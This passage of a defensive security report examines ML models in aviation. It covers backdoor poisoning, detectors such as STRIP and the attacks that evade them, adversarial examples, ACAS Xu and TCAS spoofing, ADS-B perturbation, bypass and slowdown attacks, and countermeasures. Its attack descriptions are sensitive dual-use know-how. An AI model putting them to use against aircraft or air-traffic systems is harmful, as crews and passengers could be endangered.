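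A smaller attack is harder to find. If a contractor shifted just 40 labels, all at one small airport, a random sample of 3,000 pictures would miss all of them about 30% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would require a sample of about 7,200. If the airport had 200 pictures in the data set, checking 13 of them would give the same chance. But if every airport had 200 pictures, checking 13 from each would mean checking 6,500 in total, so this approach reduces the number of checks substantially only if the developer can predict which airports an attacker would choose.

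### Screening data and limiting the effect of poison

Software can check every training example, but it often misses well-hidden poisoned ones. NIST describes an early method that drops an example if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. This can catch crude poisoning but would pass most backdoor examples, which hardly affect accuracy on clean pictures. Activation clustering looks for backdoors by recording the values inside a trained network as it processes each training picture. Pictures with a trigger can form a separate group because the network relies on different features to classify them. According to NIST, such methods work less well when the attacker controls a smaller share of the data.

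NSA also recommends adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poisoned data. This could weaken the effect of shifted runway corners, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest it is not a reliable defence against backdoors.

Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the certified defences that NIST lists, works even if nobody can identify the poisoned examples. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes the answer with the most votes. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so k of them can change at most k votes. If the winning answer leads by more than 2k votes, those examples cannot have changed the result.

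For the guarantee to cover 100 poisoned pictures, the landing aid would need at least 201 models that all agreed, each trained on fewer than 500 of the 100,000 pictures. The aircraft's computer would have to run all 201. If the developer started them all from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

### Training computers and accounts

ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must separate these environments from other systems and give users and programs only the permissions they need. Non-public training data may be kept only in these environments. A developer could meet this requirement by putting its training computers on a network with no route to the internet and bringing files in through a single server that checks them. An intruder in the company's email system would then have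 no direct path to the data, and a malicious library would be less able to send out stolen weights.

The import server would be an obvious target, as Artifactory was for the AI models that later broke into Hugging Face, so developers should update and monitor it as carefully as the training computers. Isolation also doesn't stop poisoned data in an approved delivery or an employee who misuses a legitimate account.

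The NSA recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where other software cannot read or alter the data. An enclave can protect a training run from an intruder elsewhere on the machine, but not from malicious code that the developer has loaded into it.

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. A labelling account needs only to write labels for its assigned pictures. The account that runs the training job needs to read the data but not change it, and a programmer should need a colleague's approval before new training code runs. Developers should also test these permissions, because a configuration mistake like the one at Hugging Face can give an ordinary account administrator rights. Even with correct permissions, an administrator can abuse their access. Sending the logs to a system that the administrator cannot edit makes abuse easier to discover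 but does not prevent it.

### Imported models and libraries

ETSI requires an inventory of assets that shows how they depend on one another. The developer can list the exact version and hash of each software library and block anything not on the list. This stops an attacker from swapping a file during download, and it lets the developer find every affected model when someone reports a compromised library. It does not catch a library that was already malicious when the developer approved it.

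Under ETSI's standard, developers who supply model components to others must publish the components' hashes. An operator who chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other controls. Developers and operators must repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. Repeating them would reveal false accuracy claims or a damaged file but probably not a backdoor.

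For pretrained models, NSA recommends obtaining assurances from the supplier about the training data and using caution if the supplier gives none. Some model file formats can run hidden code. A developer can reduce this risk by opening unfamiliar model files on an isolated machine and copying out only the weights, though the copied weights could still contain a backdoor.

NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". Attackers who control the training program or its settings are particularly difficult to defend against.

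### Repeating a training run

A malicious training program can add triggers to pictures in memory and leave the stored data clean. To detect this, the developer needs a record of everything that determines the result: the data set's hash, the versions of the program and its libraries, the settings, the hardware and the random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The weights are then a function of these inputs:

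w = Train(D, code, settings, hardware, seed)

A second team that repeats the training run on separate computers should get the same weights. ETSI requires an audit trail covering models and data sets but does not require a repeat run. For a model small enough to run on board an aircraft, the extra computing should be manageable.

Getting identical weights takes some care because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.1 equals 0.1, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.1) equals 0, since −999.9 rounds to −1000. Training hardware splits sums among many parallel units, which may finish in a different order each time, and the differences can grow over thousands of updates. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat. NIST names such non-deterministic behaviour as one reason training is hard to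 verify. If the weights do not match, the teams can only compare how the two models behave, and they would miss a backdoor unless somebody happened to use the trigger.

Matching weights rule out interference with one run, provided that the attacker did not reach both teams' computers. They do not reveal poisoning in anything the runs share, such as the data, a library or the training code, so someone also has to review the code. The randomness used during training needs protection too. NIST cites an attack that manipulates it to make the model less accurate on chosen classes. To reduce this risk, someone outside the training team could choose the random seed, and the second team could check that the program used it.

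### Signing the finished model

After training, an attacker could replace the weights before the next team receives them. The developer can make such a replacement detectable by signing the model inside the training environment, before anyone copies it elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a common format for these signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that a separate signature file lists every file in the model with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, so replacing the weights, the configuration or an included data set invalidates it.

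The format accepts certificates from a company's own system, self-signed certificates, plain keys, or temporary keys linked to an online identity. These differ in how well they establish who signed the model. For example, a self-signed certificate links a model to a particular key, but the recipient needs another way to learn whose key it is.

OpenSSF stresses that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is usually not the team that deploys it. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that two large model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted the signing format. In aviation, the developer must sign the model again after pruning and quantising, because those steps produce new files. Each new signature should cover the hash of the earlier version so that an investigator can trace the inference model back to its training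 run. Avionics can then check the signature when loading the model.

A valid signature shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. A developer who unknowingly trains a backdoored model will still sign it. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that current model signing covers stored files but not where the training data came from. Maruseac and colleagues describe plans to add information about training data to the signing format.

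### Testing a model for backdoors

A developer can also search the finished model for hidden behaviour. One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, a program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer whatever else is in the picture. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Another approach is to train a second model to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. NIST says this can require thousands of example models.

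*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking inputs while the model is in use. The method works because an ordinary trigger forces the same answer in almost any picture. The model's answers vary when it reads an 8 blended with various other digits, but it keeps answering 7 if the 8 also has a trigger that means "7".

The method works as follows:

1. Take the suspect picture x and draw N clean pictures at random from a set that the developer has kept aside.
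2. Blend x with each of them to make N mixed pictures.
3. Run the model on every mixed picture and record the probability y_i that it gives to each class i.
4. Calculate the entropy of each result, H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, and average these values to obtain H. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class and 2 if it divides its confidence equally among four.
5. Flag x if H is at or below a threshold.

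The developer sets the threshold using only clean pictures. Gao and colleagues assumed that the entropy of clean pictures follows a normal distribution and set the threshold at the value below which 1% of clean pictures would fall. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each of five cases.

| Pictures | Trigger | Triggered pictures missed at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 1.85% |
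| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Small pattern | 0% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Large pattern | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0% |

The result for the square trigger contradicts the paper's statement that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%. Accepting 3% false alarms reduced misses for that trigger to 0.75%. STRIP also detected a nearly transparent trigger and one that covered the whole picture. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough. On a data-centre graphics processor, they added 6.1 milliseconds to the model's usual 4.6. A small avionics processor would probably need longer.

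Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance in the cockpit. If the landing aid processed ten pictures a second during a two-minute approach, STRIP would flag about 12 of the 1,200 by mistake. The system could wait for several flags in a row before alerting the pilot, but successive pictures may be so similar that one false flag is followed by others.

The landing aid also outputs a position rather than a class, so the developer could replace entropy with the spread of predicted positions across the blends. This might expose a trigger that always places the runway at the same point. But if the trigger shifts the predicted position by a fixed distance, the prediction still depends on the rest of the picture. The spread could then look normal, and the test would miss the backdoor.

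### Attacks on the detectors

Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own experiments. They trained a backdoor to work on seven chosen classes of picture. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. They acknowledged that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers when the defender has no triggered examples to study.

STRIP was also tested against an attack designed to defeat it. The attacker blended triggered pictures with others, gave the mixtures random labels and added them to the training data, which taught the model to vary its answers. Clean and triggered pictures then had similar entropy, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. However, the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3, far higher than in a normal model, which could alert a developer to the problem.

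*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoids this sign. In its experiments, retraining a model with an additional objective matched the entropy of triggered pictures to that of clean ones, so a threshold could no longer separate them. The attacker retrains a copy of the model to find which weights to change, then overwrites those weights in the memory of a system already in service. Because this requires no access to the developer's own training, a secure training environment gives no protection against it.

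Other detectors depend on similar assumptions. NIST notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, while newer triggers can change with the image or use ordinary objects. It also cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, the landing aid might learn to locate a runway by a nearby hangar. Whether the hangar is a trigger or a harmless shortcut depends on whether an attacker planted that link in the training data.

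### Undetectable backdoors and buying a model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better detectors cannot solve the problem in general. They considered a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer. Let f be the honest model and f̃ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every practical test T gives practically the same results on both:

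|Pr[T(f) = 1] − Pr[T(f̃) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here ε is too small to be useful, and "practical" means that the test finishes in a reasonable time.

Their first construction works for any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The supplier adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, the model changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like f. The supplier can activate the backdoor by slightly altering an input so that it contains a signature. A tester who found an input on which the backdoored model differed from f would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. Someone who can read the weights might find the signature check.

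The second construction remains undetectable even if the customer has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. One type of model multiplies the input by random weights and takes cosines of the results, and only its final layer is trained. The supplier trains that layer honestly but chooses weights that look random and conceal a secret direction. Moving the input a certain distance in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, which changes the answer. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to modern cryptography, is hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple random neural network under a different assumption.

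The landing aid's network is not one of these simple models, so the second proof does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in it from an expert with full access to the weights. The backdoor from the first proof would be hard to exploit through a camera, because sunlight, haze and sensor noise would disturb the exact values the signature needs. It might be easier to exploit in the conflict tool, which receives some inputs as numbers in radio messages, although combining them with radar data could also disturb a signature.

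The result means that a buyer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing a model on a set of inputs, and may not be able to by inspecting its weights. Further training on clean data is not a reliable remedy, since Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to build a backdoor that survives it.

The conflict tool's supplier therefore needs evidence about how the other company built the pretrained trajectory model. Ideally, it would obtain the data, code and settings, choose the random seed itself and repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a proof of correct training must also cover the random numbers, because their second construction alters only those numbers. The supplier would still have to check the data for poisoning.

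A seller may refuse to share this material for commercial reasons. ETSI requires due diligence on external suppliers, and the buyer could ask for the certification that NSA recommends, but a dishonest seller would also sign it. Otherwise, the buyer can train a model on its own recordings or treat the purchased model as untrusted. If the model is untrusted, the older conflict alarm must work without the model's predictions, so that a backdoor in the model cannot also silence the alarm.

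## How can an attacker mislead a model in service, and what limits the harm?

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a model in service give a wrong output, without altering the model's training data or weights. Clean training data and valid signatures do not prevent this, because the attack works on the model the developer meant to release.

### How a small change causes a large error

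The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds the results to get a score:

s = Σ w_i x_i

Suppose the model answers "runway" if the score is positive and "no runway" if it is negative. It has 10,000 inputs, the brightness values of a 100 × 100 picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε = 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes push the score in the same direction, by a total of

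Δs = ε Σ |w_i| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1

A picture that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the model wrongly detects a runway. A person would hardly notice the change, since 0.01 of the brightness range is less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital picture.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of it cancels. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each input moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by ε√(Σ w_i²) = 0.01, a hundredth of the change in the attack. A model that passes every test with noisy pictures can therefore still fail against an attacker.

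A neural network is not linear, but very close to any one input it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient takes the place of the weights: it gives the rate at which the error L changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, takes one step in the worst direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f̂(x; w), y))

Other methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. This calculation requires the model's weights, but an attacker who lacks them can use a copy of the model or a different model built for the same task. Inputs altered in this way are called "adversarial examples". The review *Explainable AI* notes, in its account of the research that introduced the term, that the same example often misleads networks with different designs and training data.

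### Changing the data or changing the scene

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes physical attacks from digital ones, which alter the pixels after the camera captures the image. In the landing aid, a digital attack requires access to the cable, memory or software between the camera and the model. Someone with that access could instead substitute a recording of another approach, so the main reason to make a subtle change is that it is harder to detect.

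A physical attack needs no access to the aircraft, but the attacker loses control over individual pixels, and distance makes this worse. If the landing aid's camera spreads a 60-degree view over 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers about 1 metre at a distance of 2 km. An upright board would have to be about 10 metres tall to span ten pixels. A pattern painted on the ground would have to be about 200 metres long to span as many, because an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach sees the ground almost edge-on. Airport staff would probably notice either. At 500 metres, the board would need to be only 2.6 metres tall and the pattern 50 metres long, but by then the aircraft is seconds from landing and the pilot is looking at the runway.

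Projected light has to be visible in daylight, since the landing aid works only by day. A bright light aimed at the camera is more plausible, but it would mostly blind the system, which should then raise its validity flag.

False radio signals are the most plausible physical attack on a moving aircraft, because they travel for kilometres and many aviation receivers cannot check who sent them. They also allow some of the precision of a digital attack, because the sender chooses the numbers in a position report.

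Most tests of printed patterns involve overhead cameras. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches reduced a detector's average precision by up to 87.86% when the attacker knew the model's internals and by up to 85.48% when the attacker did not. A patch could work beside its target without covering it. The physical tests used scaled-down scenes, so they don't show how well a full-size patch would work against a camera on an aircraft. Attackers can try to make a pattern work outdoors by simulating weather while they design it, but Woo (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that this does not necessarily help.

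### Experiments with cameras on aircraft

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attack as one of three significant challenges for networks that detect runways. The most detailed experiments on runway cameras concern taxiing rather than landing, and researchers ran them in X-Plane, a flight simulator.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examined TaxiNet, which uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers drew an artificial tyre mark on the runway but left it out of later experiments because its effect was negligible. This is only weak evidence that TaxiNet would resist an attack, because the mark imitated ordinary wear and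 was not optimised to mislead the network.

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) searched for difficult scenes by generating altered runway pictures for a simulated taxiing aircraft. Steering to the centreline had a higher calculated cost in both examples shown, but this does not necessarily mean that the aircraft would leave the runway.

Reducing the picture's size may make such attacks harder. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a simulated Cessna Caravan steered by a network that received only 8 × 16 values from each picture, and suggests that this could make the network less sensitive to changed pixels. In the linear formula, cutting the inputs from 10,000 to 128 reduces the worst shift from 1 to about 0.013 if the average weight stays the same, but the remaining weights would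 probably be larger. The landing aid could not shrink its pictures this far because a distant runway would disappear.

Published attacks on camera systems that detect other aircraft are hard to find. *AVOIDDS* (2023) provides a public image dataset and a simulator that runs a detector in a complete collision-avoidance loop. Researchers could use it to measure whether hiding an aircraft from the detector in a few images would lead to a collision.

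### Attacks on collision-avoidance networks

Collision-avoidance networks have had more attention, partly because researchers can obtain public versions. ACAS Xu is the ACAS X version for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), its tables occupy over 2 GB, while the 45 neural networks proposed to replace them would occupy about 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five instructions (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and selects the one with the lowest score.

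In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) attacked these networks in software. They wrote the network as mathematical constraints and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to chosen inputs that would give a particular wrong instruction the lowest score. The attack assumes the attacker knows all the network's weights.

| Inputs the attacker may change | Attempts | Successes | Average time per attempt |
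|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 hours |

The successes add up to 33 of 140, although the paper's text gives 32. The result for five inputs is low probably because the search ran out of time, as Kashyap and colleagues report it did in many cases. It does not mean that the network is safer when the attacker controls every input, since such an attacker could always leave one alone. When the researchers also specified which instruction should come second, only 2 of 16 attempts succeeded, but an attacker rarely needs that much control.

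The times matter because an encounter between two aircraft lasts only minutes and the inputs change throughout. An attacker would have to calculate the changes in advance and make the real encounter match the calculation. A related network, HCAS, was easier to attack. Of 28 attempts, 20 worked, and even the slowest group averaged 41 seconds.

### False signals and real equipment

No laboratory appears to have attacked a neural network inside certified avionics. However, researchers have tested conventional collision-avoidance systems with false signals, and a neural network that replaced the conventional logic would receive the same signals.

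Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated an attacker on the ground who fakes an aircraft by radio. They ran the official ACAS X code, which uses lookup tables, on 6,000 real flight paths recorded around six airports. The attacker triggered an alert in 44% of runs, and in 79% when the target was at low altitude. The target deviated by 590 feet on average, though the attacker could not steer it precisely. An unexpected climb of that size could use up more than half of the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers often keep between aircraft.

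ACAS X will eventually replace TCAS, which most airliners carry today. TCAS had resisted attack because it measures distance itself instead of trusting a reported position. It sends a question by radio and times the answer:

R = (c/2)(ΔT − 128 μs)

Here c is the speed of light, ΔT is the time until the answer arrives, and 128 microseconds is the fixed delay before every aircraft answers. An error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance to the other aircraft by 150 metres, so a false answer needs very accurate timing. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, achieved this timing with commercially available hardware and made a certified TCAS test system order evasive manoeuvres against aircraft that did not exist. They calculated that the attack could work from up to 4.2 km away.

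It is disputed whether anyone has attacked TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, on an aircraft in flight. 9colonne's *Possible cyberattacks on airliners* reports that ten aircraft landing at Reagan Washington National Airport received unusual TCAS alerts on 1 March 2025. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues argue from public flight data that an in-flight attack on TCAS has already happened. They reproduced the method they consider most likely and made an aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than it was. The Federal Aviation Administration and Senator Ted Cruz instead blamed tests of counter-drone equipment, according to Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (2025). Cruz said that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS despite an earlier warning, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns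 Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied involvement, and the investigation was still open when FLYING published *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

If the counter-drone tests caused the alerts, stray signals misled TCAS on real flights, which suggests the weakness can matter outside the laboratory. The evidence does not establish a deliberate attack.

### Experiments with ground models

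The conflict tool depends partly on ADS-B broadcasts, so an attacker who can alter them could mislead it about a real aircraft without inventing a fake one. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* describes "gradual attacks", which shift a reported altitude or position a little at a time so that no single message looks wrong.

*Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on four models designed to catch false broadcasts. Each model learns what normal flights look like, predicts or reconstructs the incoming data, and raises an alarm if its output differs too much from the data received. The researchers trained the models on recordings of 50 flights and tested them on 40 others with simulated anomalies added.

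On one flight, the first model wrongly flagged 5 of 121 normal data points before the attack and all 121 after it. Across the 40 flights, it flagged more than 90% of the normal data after the attack. But the attack did not hide real anomalies. On the single flight, the number the model missed fell from 9 to 2, perhaps because the changes made everything look less normal. An attacker trying to hide a false track would want the opposite effect, and the experiment does not show how difficult that would be.

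Luo and colleagues consider the attack fast enough for live use because their program altered 100 data points in 5.63 seconds and aircraft broadcast about once a second. However, the method also uses the six points that follow each point it alters, so someone tampering with another aircraft's live broadcasts would have to predict those points or delay the messages. The test used only stored recordings and no radio.

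Researchers have also attacked flight-path prediction models, which are the closest to the conflict tool. In *New Reliability Studies of Data-Driven Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, Hashemi, Botez and Grigorie (2020) tested six models on US traffic data and misled all of them with altered inputs. In *Dynamic Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum Iterative Attack With Small Perturbation for 4D-Flight Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that very small input changes disrupted four newer models. Neither result shows that an attacker could hide a conflict, which would require an error that moves one predicted path away from another at the right moment and still looks plausible to the controller.

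### Stopping the model from running, or slowing it down

In a bypass attack, the attacker prevents the system from invoking the model. Ordinary software decides when a model runs and which data it receives, and the attacker targets that decision. If the conflict tool saves time by skipping pairs of aircraft whose reported altitudes are far apart, a false altitude could make it skip a pair that is actually close in altitude, and the model would never examine that pair. If the tool also discards tracks that look faulty, the attack by Luo and colleagues could become a bypass, because genuine aircraft that a monitor rejects as anomalies would be missing from the predictions.

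Smith and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to restrict it to warnings or switch it to standby. An attacker can exploit this tendency by causing repeated false alarms. Longo and colleagues devised a technical attack that denies the use of TCAS by exploiting its own features, without jamming the radio channel.

Developers can limit bypass by making every omission visible. The conflict tool could compare the number of aircraft pairs it should have checked with the number it did check. If it skips an aircraft, the display should mark that aircraft as "not assessed", since a controller would otherwise take the absence of a warning to mean there is no conflict. These measures do not help if the false altitude also removes the pair from the expected count.

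A slowdown attack delays a model's answer. The landing aid's network performs nearly the same calculations for every picture, so an attacker has little to exploit there, although the software that processes its output may take longer when a scene contains many runway-like shapes. The conflict tool is more exposed because its work grows with the number of pairs of tracks, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n tracks. If an attacker adds 200 false tracks to 200 real ones, the number of pairs rises from 19,900 to 79,800, about four times as many.

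Avionics developers already check execution time when they verify the finished model, as Cima and colleagues describe. For security, the test needs to use the worst input an attacker could construct, which may take much longer to process than the busiest normal traffic. The system can put a time limit on each calculation, stamp each answer with the time of its input and remove old answers from the display. But an attacker who can repeatedly trigger the time limit can take the tool out of service. Examining the closest pairs first preserves the most urgent warnings, unless the attacker places the false tracks close together.

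### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on inputs that an attacker has altered. Ordinary training minimises the error on each example. Adversarial training minimises the largest error that any allowed change δ can cause:

min_w Σ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(f̂(x + δ; w), y)

In adversarial training, a program alters inputs to mislead the current model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the weights change. This multiplies the computation needed for training, because each update requires several attack steps. Developers can also use the altered inputs as test cases. EASA counts robustness among the main challenges its guidance addresses.

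Luo and colleagues added 20 of their 40 attacked flights to the training data and tested on the other 20. Accuracy recovered to more than 75% in all four models, after a strong attack had reduced it to roughly 50%, but the first model had scored 94% on the sample flight before the attack. The researchers used the same attack with the same settings for training and testing, so a different attack might lower accuracy further.

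For camera models, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* reports good performance and robustness to attack on real and synthetic runway images. *Systematic review of trends in deep learning for UAV cybersecurity* warns that such gains apply to the attack types and conditions tested in each experiment, and do not show that a model will perform as well in the field. For instance, a landing aid trained against tiny pixel changes might still misread a large board beside the runway.

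### Proving that small changes cannot matter

A mathematical proof can show that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of. The proof for the linear model takes one line. A change of up to 0.01 per input moves the score by at most 1, so it cannot alter the answer for a picture that scores 1.2. For a picture that scores 0.4, the proof covers only changes smaller than 0.004 per input.

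For an ACAS Xu network, suppose that instruction k has the lowest score at input x. The proof must show that

s_k(x′) < s_j(x′) for every other instruction j and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

The network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers, and each passes on a positive value unchanged or replaces a negative one with zero. For any given combination of these neuron states, the network is linear and straightforward to check. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to examine separately, but most neurons cannot change state within a small region, so a checking program can rule out most of the combinations together.

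*DeepSafe* (2017) applied this approach to one of the 45 networks and found some inputs that produced a wrong answer even though nearby inputs produced the correct one. Specialists in the system confirmed these errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. The proofs rule out every wrong instruction in 125 regions, but only particular wrong instructions in the other 52. Some networks also violate safety properties that researchers have stated for them, according to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), which tests ways to repair such networks.

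These proofs apply to single answers in limited regions. A pilot or autopilot acts on a long series of answers, each of which affects the next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* points out that no proof ruled out a collision from every starting position. Proof is also much harder for the landing aid, which has many more inputs and a larger network. A board beside the runway changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof that allows only small changes to each pixel does not cover it.

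Neither adversarial training nor a robustness proof can help when false radio signals lead a model to respond correctly to a situation that does not exist. If an attacker fakes an aircraft on a collision course, the correct instruction for that input is to turn, and both a perfectly robust network and the original table would give that instruction.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The system can instead check whether an input resembles the training data and ignore the model's answer if it does not. Cima and colleagues call this check essential to guaranteeing performance on new data. It works best against crude attacks, such as a covered lens or an aircraft that appears to jump 10 km.

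A careful attacker keeps the input looking ordinary. In *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, Panda and Guo (2025) found that conventional intrusion detectors for drones often fail to distinguish stealthy attacks from input that is merely unfamiliar. Their own detector did significantly better, but an attacker could design new inputs against it too.

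A system can also use the model's uncertainty to limit the damage without a yes-or-no alarm. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) tested this in a driving simulator at 20 metres per second. A patch on the road made the original system drift well out of its lane, while a version that took uncertainty into account deviated much less. The landing aid could similarly rely less on its camera when the uncertainty rises, but this would not limit the harm from an attack that leaves the uncertainty estimate unchanged.

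An ADS-B spoofing detector can examine the radio signal as well as the message. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that catches a false transmitter even if the reported flight path is plausible. In tests with real transmissions in a shielded chamber, it outperformed simpler methods. But an attacker may be able to evade this detector because it is itself a neural network.

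### Independent sensors and a fallback

A second sensor helps if the attacker cannot mislead both at once. The conflict tool can compare each broadcast position with radar. Ground stations can also calculate where a message came from by comparing the times at which they receive it, although Luo and colleagues note that this requires several stations and is expensive. Encryption would address the cause, but it requires changing a protocol that aircraft use worldwide.

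The number of sensors can be a misleading measure of protection, because one attack may deceive several of them. Two cameras see the same board beside the runway, and ADS-B and TCAS share a radio channel. The radio beams of an instrument landing system are an obvious cross-check for the landing aid, but they also lack authentication. Engineers should therefore ask how an attacker could make both sensors give the same false answer. They should also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If the tool discards every disputed track, an attacker can bypass the model by causing a disagreement.

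Averaging over time is a weaker check. If the landing aid averages its last ten positions, a 20-pixel error in one picture moves the displayed position by only 2 pixels, but an attack that causes the same error in all ten pictures moves it by the full 20.

A fallback provides the function without the model. The landing aid's fallback is the pilot's view of the runway, and the conflict tool's is the older alarm. The older alarm is fully independent only if it has its own source of tracks, because a false position that misleads the model could also mislead the alarm. The alarm also leaves controllers only a minute or two to act instead of twenty, so a centre that has increased its traffic in reliance on the model needs a plan to reduce that traffic quickly.

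### Do redundancy and people already contain the risk?

There is good evidence that misleading a model often does not change how the system around it behaves. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested this with patches on simulated roads. On a straight road, the patches made the model aim left, but the car never received a command to turn left. On a bend, rules based on GPS corrected the model's error. When the researchers switched off those rules, the attack still failed because the steering controller did not pass the error on. The researchers concluded that such attacks are "difficult or even impossible in some situations".

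Aviation has more layers of this kind than road traffic. The landing aid cannot steer the aircraft, and the pilot can see the runway. Controllers monitor radar, the older alarm detects conflicts, and TCAS is the backup if both fail. An attacker would have to defeat several of these layers within the same few minutes, and research on TCAS and ACAS X shows that defeating even one takes considerable skill.

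However, procedures sometimes require people to set aside their own judgement. Pilots must obey a TCAS instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and Smith and colleagues report that pilots should respond within five seconds. The rule to obey TCAS followed a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller's opposite instruction. Controllers must not interfere until the pilots report that they are clear. These rules prevent accidents when the alert is genuine, but they also make it unlikely that the pilot or the controller will stop a false one.

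People also have little to prompt them to check a small error or a missing warning, and they may have nothing to check it against. In the driving experiment, the car could use a GPS route to correct the model. If the flight plan and the broadcasts are both false, the conflict tool has no comparable source for where an aircraft will be in twenty minutes.

The risk therefore depends more on how much time and information whoever checks the model has than on the number of checks. In good daylight, the pilot's view should probably limit the harm from most attacks on the landing aid. Radar and the older alarm should catch most conflicts hidden by an attack on the conflict tool, but late. Protection is weakest where equipment acts on a model's output immediately. Some aircraft already fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres without waiting for the pilot, and connecting a camera-based traffic detector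 to an autopilot, as Avidyne intends, would also remove the pilot's check.

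## How can a model's weights be stolen, and how can theft be prevented?

Extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, without permission. It alters nothing, so the equipment keeps working normally and the owner may never notice. In 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association called the extraction of deployed models a "model logic threat" and found that industry guidance did not address it.

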